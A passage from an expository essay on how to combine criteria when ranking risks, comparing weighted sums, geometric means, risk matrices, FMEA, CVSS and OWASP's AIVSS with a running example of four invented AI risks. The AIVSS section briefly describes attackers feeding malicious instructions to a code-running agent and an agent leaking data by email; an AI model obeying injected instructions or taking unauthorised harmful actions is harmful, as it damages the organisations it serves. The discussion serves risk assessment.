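C's rank therefore depends heavily on its likelihood score, which is probably the least reliable number in the table. Ten extra points of likelihood would add 2.1 to A's geometric mean but 12.7 to C's. If one expert gives C a likelihood of 5 and another gives it 20, C's geometric mean is 30.2 with the first score and 52.5 with the second. C ranks first if its likelihood is 22 or higher. In the weighted sum, C ranks first with any of these scores.

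Analysts can find out whether someone's rate of exchange between criteria varies by asking about trade-offs at several points. They usually ask for only one trade-off for each pair of criteria. *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019) presents a method in which they ask for several, compare how well different formulas fit the answers, and allow for uncertainty in those answers. Four experts on the ecological state of rivers tried the method, and their answers confirmed that non-additive formulas were worth considering.

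The running example shows why one question may be too few to distinguish the sum from the geometric mean. Suppose a risk scores 60 on likelihood and 50 on severity, and an analyst asks the committee how far severity would have to rise to keep the overall concern the same if likelihood fell to 50. Both rules imply an answer of 60, so this question can't distinguish them. If likelihood instead fell from 20 to 10, with severity still starting at 50, the sum would again imply 60 but the geometric mean would imply 100.

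Multiplication also makes the ranking depend on where each scale's zero is set. Suppose the committee decides that its old zero for likelihood was too low and adds 10 points to every likelihood score. Each weighted sum rises by 4, so the order stays the same. The geometric means become 57.9 for B, 52.5 for C, 52.2 for D and 50.2 for A, so C moves from last place to second. The Government Analysis Function warns that the zero is usually arbitrary, which is a stronger objection to multiplying than to adding.

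Changing a column's units does not affect a ranking by geometric mean, because dividing the whole column by a constant divides every geometric mean by the same factor. Tofallis's two job candidates, whose order under the sum depended on how the analyst rescaled their scores, would keep the same order with either divisor. But stretching each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 would give both A and C a geometric mean of zero.

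### Concern and merit

Most of the literature on these rules deals with scores that measure merit, where a lower score is worse. The minimum is then a severe rule, because the worst score becomes the overall score. Ecologists call it "one-out, all-out". Under this rule, a river with healthy insects but no fish gets the score for its fish. Langhans and Lienert describe the rule as pessimistic.

In a table of risks, lower scores are better, so the minimum becomes the most lenient rule available. It rates each risk by its least worrying feature, so C gets 10 because it is unlikely, however many people it might kill. A cautious committee that wants one alarming feature to be enough for a high score should use the maximum, which puts C first with 100 and B last with 60.

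The geometric mean changes its meaning in the same way. To check this, one can subtract every score from 100, so that the table measures safety, and take geometric means with the same weights. The risk with the lowest safety total is then the most worrying.

| Option | Geometric mean of concern | Rank | Geometric mean of safety | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 53.8 | 1 | 45.7 | 4 |
| D | 49.5 | 2 | 45.3 | 3 |
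| A | 48.2 | 3 | 31.0 | 2 |
| C | 39.8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. The weighted sum gives the same ranking either way, because a risk's safety total is 100 minus its concern total. An analyst who has read that the geometric mean is "stricter" than the sum, which is true when scores measure merit, could therefore apply it to a risk register and underrate the catastrophes.

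Multiplying concern scores suits criteria that matter only in combination, as likelihood and severity plausibly do, while multiplying safety scores suits criteria where failing any one is enough to cause alarm. A single table may contain both kinds of criteria.

### The multiplicative utility function

Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative function uses products without letting a zero wipe out the total:

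1 + K·U(*a*) = (1 + K·k₁u₁(*a*)) × (1 + K·k₂u₂(*a*)) × … × (1 + K·kₙuₙ(*a*)).

Each u is a score between 0 and 1, and each k is the value of moving one criterion from its lowest level to its highest while the others stay at their lowest. The formula comes from utility theory, which also covers attitudes to uncertain outcomes, but analysts use it for ordinary value functions too.

Unlike ordinary weights, the k's do not have to add up to 1, and K makes up the difference. With two criteria the formula expands to

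U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁k₂u₁u₂,

which is a sum plus a term for the two scores together. If the k's add up to less than 1, K is positive and high scores reinforce one another. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative and a second high score adds less than it would alone. If they add up to exactly 1, K is zero and the formula is the weighted sum.

Suppose the committee considers each criterion only half as worrying in isolation as its weight suggests. The k's are then 0.2 for likelihood, 0.2 for severity and 0.1 for irreversibility. A risk with top scores everywhere must still have a total of 1, so 1 + K = (1 + 0.2K)² × (1 + 0.1K), and the positive solution is K = 5. The formula simplifies to

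U = [(1 + u₁)(1 + u₂)(1 + 0.5u₃) − 1] / 5.

On a scale of 0 to 100, C scores 46.0, B 40.0, A 38.5 and D 36.7. B has overtaken A, but C still leads. If C's likelihood fell to 0, it would score 40.0, the same as B. A criterion that scores zero multiplies the rest by 1, not 0, so this "multiplicative" function only partly fixes the problem of the impossible catastrophe.

The function has one K for all combinations of criteria, so every pair reinforces each other if K is positive and overlaps if K is negative. A committee might reasonably want likelihood and severity to reinforce each other but severity and irreversibility to overlap, since people often have permanent harm in mind when they call something severe. A single K cannot do both. Langhans and Lienert point out that the function needs weaker independence conditions than the sum but analysts rarely use it, possibly because of the extra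 constant.

### What people choose when asked

Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The need for unconventional value aggregation techniques* that additive rules dominate in practice because they are simple, require few questions and have software available, and because preference independence is appealing. None of these reasons shows that people's preferences are additive. A few studies have asked people about their preferences directly.

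Langhans and Lienert interviewed five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer about how to judge river restoration, in two rounds of sessions lasting two to five hours each. They explained the sum, the minimum and the multiplicative function with diagrams, then let the experts choose one for each branch of a hierarchy of objectives. In one of their examples, a river's fish are in a very bad state and its bottom-dwelling animals are in a very good one. With equal weights, the sum gives the river a medium score for biodiversity.

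The experts drew nonlinear value functions for 81 per cent of the 74 measures with a continuous scale. They chose the multiplicative function in 37 of 49 cases and the sum in the other twelve, though the researchers assumed one of those twelve. Nobody chose the minimum. Most of the additive choices came from the hydraulic engineer, who preferred the sum throughout. He knew that it misrepresented objectives that depend on one another, but considered it more transparent and harder to manipulate.

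Reichert and colleagues worked with staff from Swiss federal and cantonal authorities and environmental consultancies to describe the ideal physical state of a lake shore. The resulting functions were strongly non-additive. Some were not even concave, so in places an improvement was worth more the better the shore already was. Reichert and colleagues want analysts to test the sum's assumptions during the interviews rather than abandon it. Testing can also increase confidence in the sum where it fits.

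The most recent of these studies, *Evaluating childbirth options for women with obesity* (Wyss, Lienert and Aubry, 2026), compared five ways of giving birth on eight goals, including complications, the experience of care and cost. Wyss and colleagues asked a woman with obesity, a midwife and an obstetrician whether good performance on one goal could fully make up for poor performance on another. All three said no, so the researchers used a power mean with γ = 0.2. They took this value from earlier applications and did not elicit it from the three participants.

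In that study, a check with γ = 1 brought the options' totals closer together but left the rankings largely unchanged, and vaginal birth remained the best option for all three people. It did at least as well as caesarean birth on most goals, so there was little to trade off. With γ = 0.2, the four AI risks would rank B, D, A, C, which puts C last even though it ranks first under the sum.

That value should not be carried over to a risk table anyway. The three people in the childbirth study were judging merit, and they did not want a good result to hide a bad one. A γ below 1 helps prevent this when higher scores mean more merit, but it lets a reassuring score hide an alarming one when higher scores mean more concern. People with the same attitude would want a γ above 1 for AI risk scores, or a γ below 1 for safety scores.

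The evidence that people reject the sum is consistent but comes from few participants. The river study had six, the trade-off method had four, and Wyss and colleagues had three, a sample they call very small and unrepresentative. All four studies took place in Switzerland, Lienert is an author of three of them, and none involved judging AI risks. The wording may also have pushed people towards "no", since few would agree that a serious complication can be "fully" compensated, even if they accept such trade-offs in practice.

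### The case for the simple sum

The best-known defence of adding is Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which argued that crude sums predict outcomes better than expert intuition. An "improper" linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised. At the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of graduate applicants' test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings their teachers later gave them, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it.

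One of his examples shows that adding can approximate a rule made entirely of products. In an experiment from 1961, people estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters had calculated the true value as *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where the letters stand for the three features, so each feature mattered more when the others were high. An equally weighted sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, against 0.84 for the average participant.

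A sum can stand in for a product under two conditions. First, a higher score on any feature must always mean a higher outcome, whatever the other features are. The AI risks meet this condition, since more likelihood, severity or irreversibility never makes a risk less worrying. Second, the features should not be negatively correlated, because different sets of weights stop producing similar results when they are. In the running example, likelihood and severity have a correlation of −0.98. The sum and the geometric mean have a correlation of −0.90, so the sum is a very poor substitute for a product here.

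An example with four invented risks doesn't show how often this happens in real registers. A long register probably includes many minor risks that score low on every criterion, and almost any rule would rank those near the bottom. The problem arises at the top of the list, among the risks that remain after the committee has set aside every risk that another dominates. With only two criteria and no ties, the order of these remaining risks on one criterion must be the reverse of their order on the other, because otherwise one would dominate another.

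Dawes reports a case of this kind, in which the Denver police wanted a more effective bullet and civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause. Researchers had ballistics experts score the available bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, then weighted the three equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The method identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them, and all sides accepted it. Only eight bullets were undominated on stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight, but which one depended on the weights.

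A more basic difference is that Dawes predicted outcomes that were later observed, such as teachers' ratings, so he could show that the sum was more accurate. A ranking of AI risks partly reflects a committee's values, and no later event will show whether the committee should have let severity make up for low likelihood.

Stewart (1996) tested additive value functions by simulating people choosing among options that did not dominate one another. He then introduced faults such as missing criteria, overlapping criteria and inconsistent answers. The functions recovered the ideal order well if the faults were moderate and the analyst took enough care over how the value of an improvement changes along each scale. This suggests that a sum can work well despite imperfect inputs, but the simulated people all had additive preferences, so the result does not cover people whose preferences are multiplicative.

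Evidence from real applications gives some support for using the sum. Langhans and Lienert cite two other studies, on water infrastructure and on medicines in hospital wastewater, in which fewer than a quarter of the value functions were linear. Treating them all as linear would not have substantially changed most of the rankings. In *Comparing multi-criteria decision analysis and integrated assessment*, Scholten, Maurer and Lienert (2017) used five models of differing complexity to evaluate thirteen plans for a Swiss water supply. The same plans came out best in all five models, though the full rankings differed. A simple model may therefore be enough for a committee that only has to choose the best plan, even if the model misranks the middle of the list.

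A simpler rule also saves time and doesn't require a number that people find hard to supply. Langhans and Lienert measured the strength of the multiplicative effect with a "synergy factor" between 0.25 and 1, where 1 meant plain addition. Where several experts judged the same aggregation, their synergy factors differed by 0.4 or more in 41 per cent of cases, while their weights differed that much in only 14 per cent. Langhans and Lienert think this is probably because multiplicative aggregation was new to all six experts. A nonlinear rule may therefore remove a known distortion but introduce a constant that committee members would set very differently.

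In the running example, the committee would only need to decide whether γ is above or below 0.55, rather than agree on an exact value. It can do this by answering the earlier trade-off question of how high severity must rise from 50 to keep the concern the same when likelihood falls from 20 to 10. If the committee names a score below about 69, C comes first, and if it names a higher one, B does.

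## Multiplied scores in everyday use

Many managers use a nonlinear rule without having chosen one, because their risk registers multiply a likelihood rating by an impact rating. A standard method for finding faults in cars also multiplies ratings. In the running example, the risk register would multiply likelihood by severity and ignore irreversibility. Dividing the product by 100 keeps the results on the familiar scale.

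| Option | Likelihood × severity ÷ 100 | Weighted sum (three criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 36 | 56 |
| D. A biased hiring system | 31.5 | 52 |
| B. An AI agent taking harmful unauthorised actions | 30 | 54 |
| C. AI help with a mass-casualty weapon | 10 | 64 |

C drops from first place to last, as it did under the geometric mean. Whether the new ranking is credible depends on what the multiplied numbers measure.

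### When a product has meaning

Multiplying a probability by a loss gives the expected loss, which is the average loss over many similar years. The multiplication works because both quantities have a true zero and meaningful ratios. For example, a probability of 0.2 is twice a probability of 0.1, and $2 million is twice $1 million.

Suppose an insurer covers a region against both A and C. The figures below are as invented as the scores.

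| Option | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| C | 0.001 | $1 billion | $1,000,000 |

C's expected loss is more than five times A's, although its product of scores is less than a third of A's. The scores understate the differences between the two. C's severity score is 2.5 times A's, but its loss is 5,000 times as large. A's likelihood score is 9 times C's, but its probability is 900 times as high.

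The new order is fragile too, because A would come first again if C's probability were below about 1 in 5,600, and the insurer has no record of past attacks from which to estimate that probability. Expected loss also treats a steady small loss and a rare ruinous one as equal if their averages match, but an insurer that could go bankrupt would not treat them as equal.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues for this reason that an analyst needs to know how the decision-maker feels about each outcome, as well as the outcomes and their probabilities. Wall uses a value function to convert every possible outcome into a payoff, then averages the payoffs, weighted by probability. In his invented earthquake example, the risk is significant for a decision-maker who sets the dividing line between gain and loss at a cost of 20, but not for one who sets it above 27.8, even though the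 earthquakes and their costs are the same.

Ratings from 1 to 5 usually have no true zero or meaningful ratios. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity", yet multiplying them seems reasonable once they are assigned numbers.

Multiplying ordinal ratings can produce a ranking that depends on the numbers chosen for the levels. Suppose one risk is rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and another is rated 2 and 3. Their products are 5 and 6, so the second ranks higher. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the products would be 16 and 8, and the first would rank higher. Both numberings are equally valid on an ordinal scale.

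### When to add instead

Some rating scales do have a definite link to quantities, because each step stands for multiplying by a fixed factor. The ratings are then logarithms, and since

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss),

the right way to combine them is to add.

Suppose the likelihood and loss levels both rise in tenfold steps, likelihood from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty and loss from $100,000 to $1 billion. The risk with ratings of 1 and 5 then has an expected loss of $100,000, and the risk with ratings of 2 and 3 has an expected loss of $10,000. Adding the ratings gives 6 and 5, which ranks the risks correctly, but multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which reverses the order. If a likelihood step were a factor of five and a loss step a factor of ten, the analyst would need to weight the likelihood rating by about 0.7 relative to loss before adding the two.

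Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers add three ratings for each hazard: its severity, how often drivers are in a situation where it could cause harm, and how hard it is to control. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. A total of 10 puts the hazard in the strictest class, D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 put it in C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

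Adding scores does not fix vaguely defined levels. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. A situation that arises six times a year does not clearly fit either level. According to Krisper, moving a hazard from D to C can halve the development effort, so a company has a reason to argue for the lower rating.

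### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Its designers colour each cell in advance, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Assessors then only have to place each risk in a cell.

The colours often rest on a formula that few users see. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix with five levels of likelihood and four of severity. Its printed scores are a weighted sum, with weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for severity, although Wall describes them as a product. In a product, these weights would not affect the order, because they would multiply every cell by the same 0.24. In the weighted sum, an event that is "almost never" likely but catastrophic scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, just above the 2.6 for one that is unlikely and serious. Multiplying the levels would reverse their order, with scores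 of 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, concludes that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs share a colour, and for others the colours do not guarantee which risk is larger.

Cox treated risk as probability times severity, each measured from 0 to 1, and proposed three minimum conditions for a risk matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets them out. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small increase in probability and severity must not move a risk directly from green to red. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

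Cox proved that a three-colour matrix with three or four equal levels on each side can meet these modest conditions in only one way. The bottom row and left column must be green. The top right cell is red in the smaller matrix, and the four top right cells are red in the larger one. All other cells are yellow. Red and green cells can't share an edge. Points of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher probability must be offset by a lower severity, while cell edges are horizontal or vertical. The curve through the middle of a shared edge would therefore leave some green points above it and some red points below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

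Even this matrix puts some pairs in the wrong order. With three equal levels on each side, a risk with a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.95 is green, with a product of 0.30. A risk with 0.35 on both is yellow, although its product is 0.12. If a committee entered the scores from the running example, C would be green and the other three yellow, because C's likelihood score is in the bottom third.

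Cox's most alarming result concerns risks whose severity falls as their probability rises. His example is a matrix with two levels of probability and two of severity. A risk is rated low if both are low, and medium if just one is high. Suppose the boundary between levels is at 0.5, and probability and severity always add up to 0.75.

| Probability | Severity | Colour | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
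| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Along this line, every medium risk has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has a product above it. The matrix therefore puts every medium–low pair in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right. The AI risks in the running example also combine high likelihood with low severity or low likelihood with high severity, which is the pattern that causes these errors.

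Krisper also describes a case, taken from earlier work by Cox and colleagues, that does not depend on such a pattern. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. On a US military matrix, both arguably count as "frequent", but the one-ounce spill is rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the ten-pound spill is rated high. The matrix fails here because its top frequency level has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same frequency rating as one.

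### How much the faults matter in practice

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. They used Canadian data on how common each infection was and severity criteria from the British health service. The rarer infections tended to be more severe (rank correlation −0.81), which is the condition Cox warned about.

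The matrix nevertheless separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly. Epstein-Barr virus, a medium risk, had a calculated risk of 90, and no infection in the low category exceeded 3. However, the calculated risks within the low category ranged a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3, and the matrix gave them all the same colour. Vatanpour and colleagues found a pair in the wrong order only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that users should keep the matrix but use it to inform decisions, not to determine them.

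The test was fairly lenient. Vatanpour and colleagues assigned each infection a severity in powers of ten to match its category, so the calculated risks and the colours rested partly on the same judgements. They also used logarithmic scales on both axes, which suit quantities that vary so widely. Lines of equal risk are straight diagonals on such scales, so a very severe but improbable risk need not be green. Wide ranges remain a problem, since a cell that spans a factor of ten on each axis spans a hundredfold range of risk.

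Practitioners' matrices are often worse designed. A review summarised in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* examined 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices as best practice. It found that most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells representing less risk than yellow ones.

Julian Talbot (2018) accepts much of Cox's analysis but defends the matrix because it gives quick results in a workshop and presents complicated information on one page. In a separate reply, Talbot objects that critics test the matrix without the information that people bring to it. A good discussion may well prevent some bad decisions, but it cannot correct the order of two risks once the assessors have recorded only the risks' colours. Talbot's defence is therefore stronger for using the matrix in a workshop than for relying on the list that results.

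Taggart and Wilke (2025) try to fix risk matrices in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, which offers a framework for weather warnings that includes a consistent way to evaluate them. Forecasters issue enough warnings to learn from the results, but a committee that rates C will hopefully never get such feedback.

For AI specifically, Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, list 64 observable factors, such as the sensitivity of the data, to replace guesses about likelihood and impact. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor raises a rating by one step from a starting point of 1. They suggest combining the ratings as

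likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5),

with all three on scales from 1 to 5. Counting factors makes the ratings easier to check, but it gives no reason to think that a rating of 4 means twice the likelihood of a 2. The last term also wipes out any risk whose controls get the top rating. A risk with the maximum likelihood and impact would then score 0, below a trivial risk with slightly weaker controls, which would score 0.2. An assessor under pressure to approve a system would only need to raise one rating.

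### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process could fail. Engineers traditionally rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number.

A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, and one rated 4, 4 and 4 scores 64. The second therefore ranks higher, even if the 10 stands for a danger to life and the 4 for a fault that only annoys the driver. Krisper notes that the severity scale combines four kinds of effect: annoyances, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and safety failures. The ranks don't specify how much worse one kind is than another. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores, so very different failures often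 tie.

Krisper asks whether a hazard is really less severe because someone can detect it. A reasonable answer is that detection lowers the chance of the failure reaching a customer. With real quantities, multiplying the loss by the probability of the fault and the probability of missing it would give an expected loss. A hazard rated 4, 4, 4 might even deserve to rank above one rated 10, 2, 2 on that basis, but we can't tell from the ratings.

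In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with "action priority" tables. Engineers still give the three ratings, but they look up the combination in a table that assigns it a high, medium or low priority. The tables emphasize severity most, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must either find an action or justify why the existing controls are adequate.

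The tables reverse some priorities. A failure in a car's design with ratings of 10, 4 and 2 has a high priority, although its old number was only 80, while one with 5, 5 and 6 has a low priority despite an old number of 150. The two failures with 40 and 64 are both low, so the tables no longer rank them wrongly, but they still don't put the dangerous one first. In Roy's terms, the industry stopped ranking failures and began sorting them. The tables also show the judgements that the multiplication had hidden.

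### Scoring software vulnerabilities

Security teams often decide which of thousands of known software flaws to fix first by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score measures severity, which here covers both the damage an attacker could do and how easy the attack is. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

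Version 3.1 mixes products and sums. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × v × x × p × u.

The letters c, i and a stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each takes the value 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four variables describe the attacker's route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

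The impact formula has the same shape as Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative function with K = −1, so each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. For a flaw that is as easy as possible to exploit, one high impact gives a score of 7.5, two give 9.1 and three give 9.8. Exploitability is a product, so one obstacle reduces the effect of all the other factors. The two parts are then added, so a flaw with maximum impact still scores 6.0 even if it is as hard as possible to exploit, whereas multiplying them would have given a score close to zero.

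The specification contains no justification for this design, so NIST (2022) compared the equation with the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. The equation's scores differed from the nearest scoring that agreed completely with those opinions by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the equation reflects what the maintainers think, but no evidence that they are right about which flaws do the most harm.

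Version 4.0, released in November 2023, dropped the equation and started from the experts' judgements. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare combinations that represented the sets, and used the answers to order the sets from least to most severe. A lookup table now supplies the score. The new version also separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to other systems connected to it, and records whether an attack depends on special conditions in the target.

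Starting from comparisons removes the need to justify multiplying, but the resulting scale is still ordinal. The base score also assumes the worst case, so CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding information about current threats and the organisation's own systems before setting priorities.

### Scores for AI agents

The software-security organisation OWASP has built AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, on top of CVSS version 4. Huang (2026) announced the current version in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The premise of AIVSS is that the same flaw does more harm in an agent that can act on it. An attacker who tricks a reporting tool into revealing a database gets the data, but an agent with the same flaw might also interpret the data and email it to a competitor.

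Assessors rate ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, its access to tools, its memory and its ability to modify itself. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is then

[B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M,

where B is the CVSS base score and F is the total for the ten features. T depends on whether attackers already use the flaw and has a default of 0.97. M is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

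In OWASP's first worked case, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to an agent that can generate and run code inside a company. The base score is 9.4 and the agent's features total 9, so the score rises by 87 per cent of the 0.6 points left below 10, to 9.9. In the second case, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, and its base score of 8.7 rises to 9.7. The difference between the two flaws shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.2.

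This compression follows from the formula. With the default T and weak safeguards, any flaw in an agent whose features total 8 scores at least 7.8, which makes it "high" or "critical". Taken literally, the formula would give 9.7 even to a flaw with a base score of 0 if the agent had all ten features. With strong safeguards, no score can exceed 6.7, so every flaw is "medium" at most. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and expects to revise it as organisations report their experience.

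OWASP tells users not to average the scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because the scale is not an interval scale. But the formula subtracts the base score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which is meaningful only on an interval scale. The formula also weights the ten features equally, so long-term memory raises the score as much as the power to act without human approval. The separate ratings could still help a security team. When most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy or tools before patching the flaw, and this advice does not depend on the exact total.

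### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, often rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. People sometimes rate the three from 1 to 5 and multiply, which has all the faults of the risk priority number. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed definitions that make the product meaningful, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted a version of them:

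- Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage points solved per 1 per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

When these are multiplied, "percentage points solved" cancels and so does "percentage increase in resources". What remains is the good done per extra dollar, which is what a funder wants to know. In calculus this is the chain rule. If G is the good done, S the share of the problem solved and R the resources already devoted to it, then

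dG/dR = (dG/dS) × (dS/d ln R) × (1/R).

The last factor shows why neglectedness matters, since a dollar is a larger proportional increase when R is small.

Suppose solving 1 per cent of the fraud problem (A) does 1 unit of good, and solving 1 per cent of the weapon problem (C) does 10. A 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of A but only 0.05 per cent of C. The world spends $5 million on A and $50 million on C, so an extra $1 million is an increase of 20 per cent for A and 2 per cent for C. The extra money would do 1 × 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of good if spent on A and 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 unit if spent on C. These numbers are invented too. If the world spent less than $25 million on C and the other figures stayed the same, the money would do more good on C.

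80,000 Hours has also scored the factors on logarithmic scales and added them, which is the correct way to combine such scores. The rankings are still open to doubt even if the arithmetic is right, because the definition of tractability is unfamiliar and people tend to answer the easier question of whether a problem seems solvable. Someone who thinks a problem is tractable because few people have worked on it counts neglectedness twice.

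Neglectedness is also a poor guide when small efforts achieve nothing. A vaccine programme may need $100 million before it produces a usable vaccine, so the first million does almost no good however neglected the disease is. The formula accounts for this only if the funder gives the problem a very low tractability score at its present level of funding. The formula can also mislead a funder whose grant would double the field's funding, because it describes the effect of a small increase. The value of R is also disputable, since a company's ordinary spending on security might count towards B and C or towards neither.

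Another objection is that the factors can be harder to estimate than their product. A funder who knows what a particular intervention costs and achieves can divide the benefit by the cost without needing R, which cancels out. The three factors help most earlier, when the funder is choosing among whole problems and has no specific proposal to cost. At that stage, though, a problem's average can hide an excellent intervention within it, such as the call-back rule against fraud.

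## Rules for criteria that interact

Two criteria interact when a high score on one changes how much a high score on the other matters. Criteria are redundant when they partly measure the same thing, so together they deserve less weight than the sum of their separate weights. For example, a committee that scores AI help with a mass-casualty weapon (C) at 100 for both severity and irreversibility may be basing both scores on the same fact, that many people would die.

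Two criteria are synergistic when high scores on both matter more than the sum of what each score would matter alone. An AI agent that can write working attack code is a limited danger on an isolated computer, and so is an incompetent agent with unrestricted internet access. An agent with both the skill and the access could break into other companies' systems. Likelihood and severity are synergistic for anyone who thinks a grave harm matters little if it almost certainly won't happen.

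### Preferences that no weights can fit

Suppose two criteria are equally important. One risk scores 100 on both, another scores 0 on both, and a third scores 100 on just one. Some committees would find the third risk nearly as alarming as the first, which implies redundancy between the criteria. Others would hardly worry until both scores were high, which implies synergy. As Grabisch and Labreuche (2004) note in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, a weighted sum cannot represent the difference between these attitudes. With equal weights, it always puts the third risk halfway between the other two.

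Their main example is a university director choosing students for a graduate course in management. The marks are out of 20.

| Student | Maths | Statistics | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 9 |

The director prefers student 2 to student 1. Both are strong in maths, and people good at maths are usually good at statistics too, so he cares more about their language skills. But he prefers student 3 to student 4, because someone weak in maths needs good statistics to show scientific ability.

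The two students in each comparison have the same maths mark, so maths cancels out of a weighted sum. Student 2 has two more points than student 1 in languages and two fewer in statistics, so preferring student 2 requires languages to have the larger weight. Preferring student 3 to student 4 requires statistics to have the larger weight, so no weighted sum fits both preferences. Curved value functions don't help, because the step from 7 to 9 in languages would still have to be worth both more and less than the step from 11 to 13 in statistics. The geometric mean and Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative function also fail, because maths contributes the same factor to both students in each comparison.

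The director's trade-off between statistics and languages depends on maths, so his preferences violate preferential independence. Marichal (2009) writes in *Aggregation functions for decision making* that people usually respond by constructing criteria that are independent, or that they assume are independent, and that this biases the evaluation.

### A weight for every group of criteria

A capacity assigns a weight to every group of criteria, including each single criterion. The empty group has a weight of 0, the full group has a weight of 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight. A group's weight is how worrying a risk would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it had the top score on every criterion in the group and 0 on all the others.

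The table gives three capacities for the running example. In the weighted sum, each group's weight is simply the total of its members' weights.

| Group | Weighted sum | Likelihood and severity synergistic | Likelihood and severity redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Severity | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Irreversibility | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood, severity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
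| Likelihood, irreversibility | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Severity, irreversibility | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Choquet integral is an aggregation rule that applies a capacity to any set of scores. The analyst puts an option's scores in order from the lowest, v₍₁₎, to the highest, v₍ₙ₎, and calculates

Ch(*a*) = v₍₁₎μ(N₁) + (v₍₂₎ − v₍₁₎)μ(N₂) + … + (v₍ₙ₎ − v₍ₙ₋₁₎)μ(Nₙ).

Here μ is the capacity, and each group Nᵢ contains the criterion in position i and all those after it. The rule goes through the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies each increase by μ(Nᵢ), the weight of the group of criteria that score at least that high.

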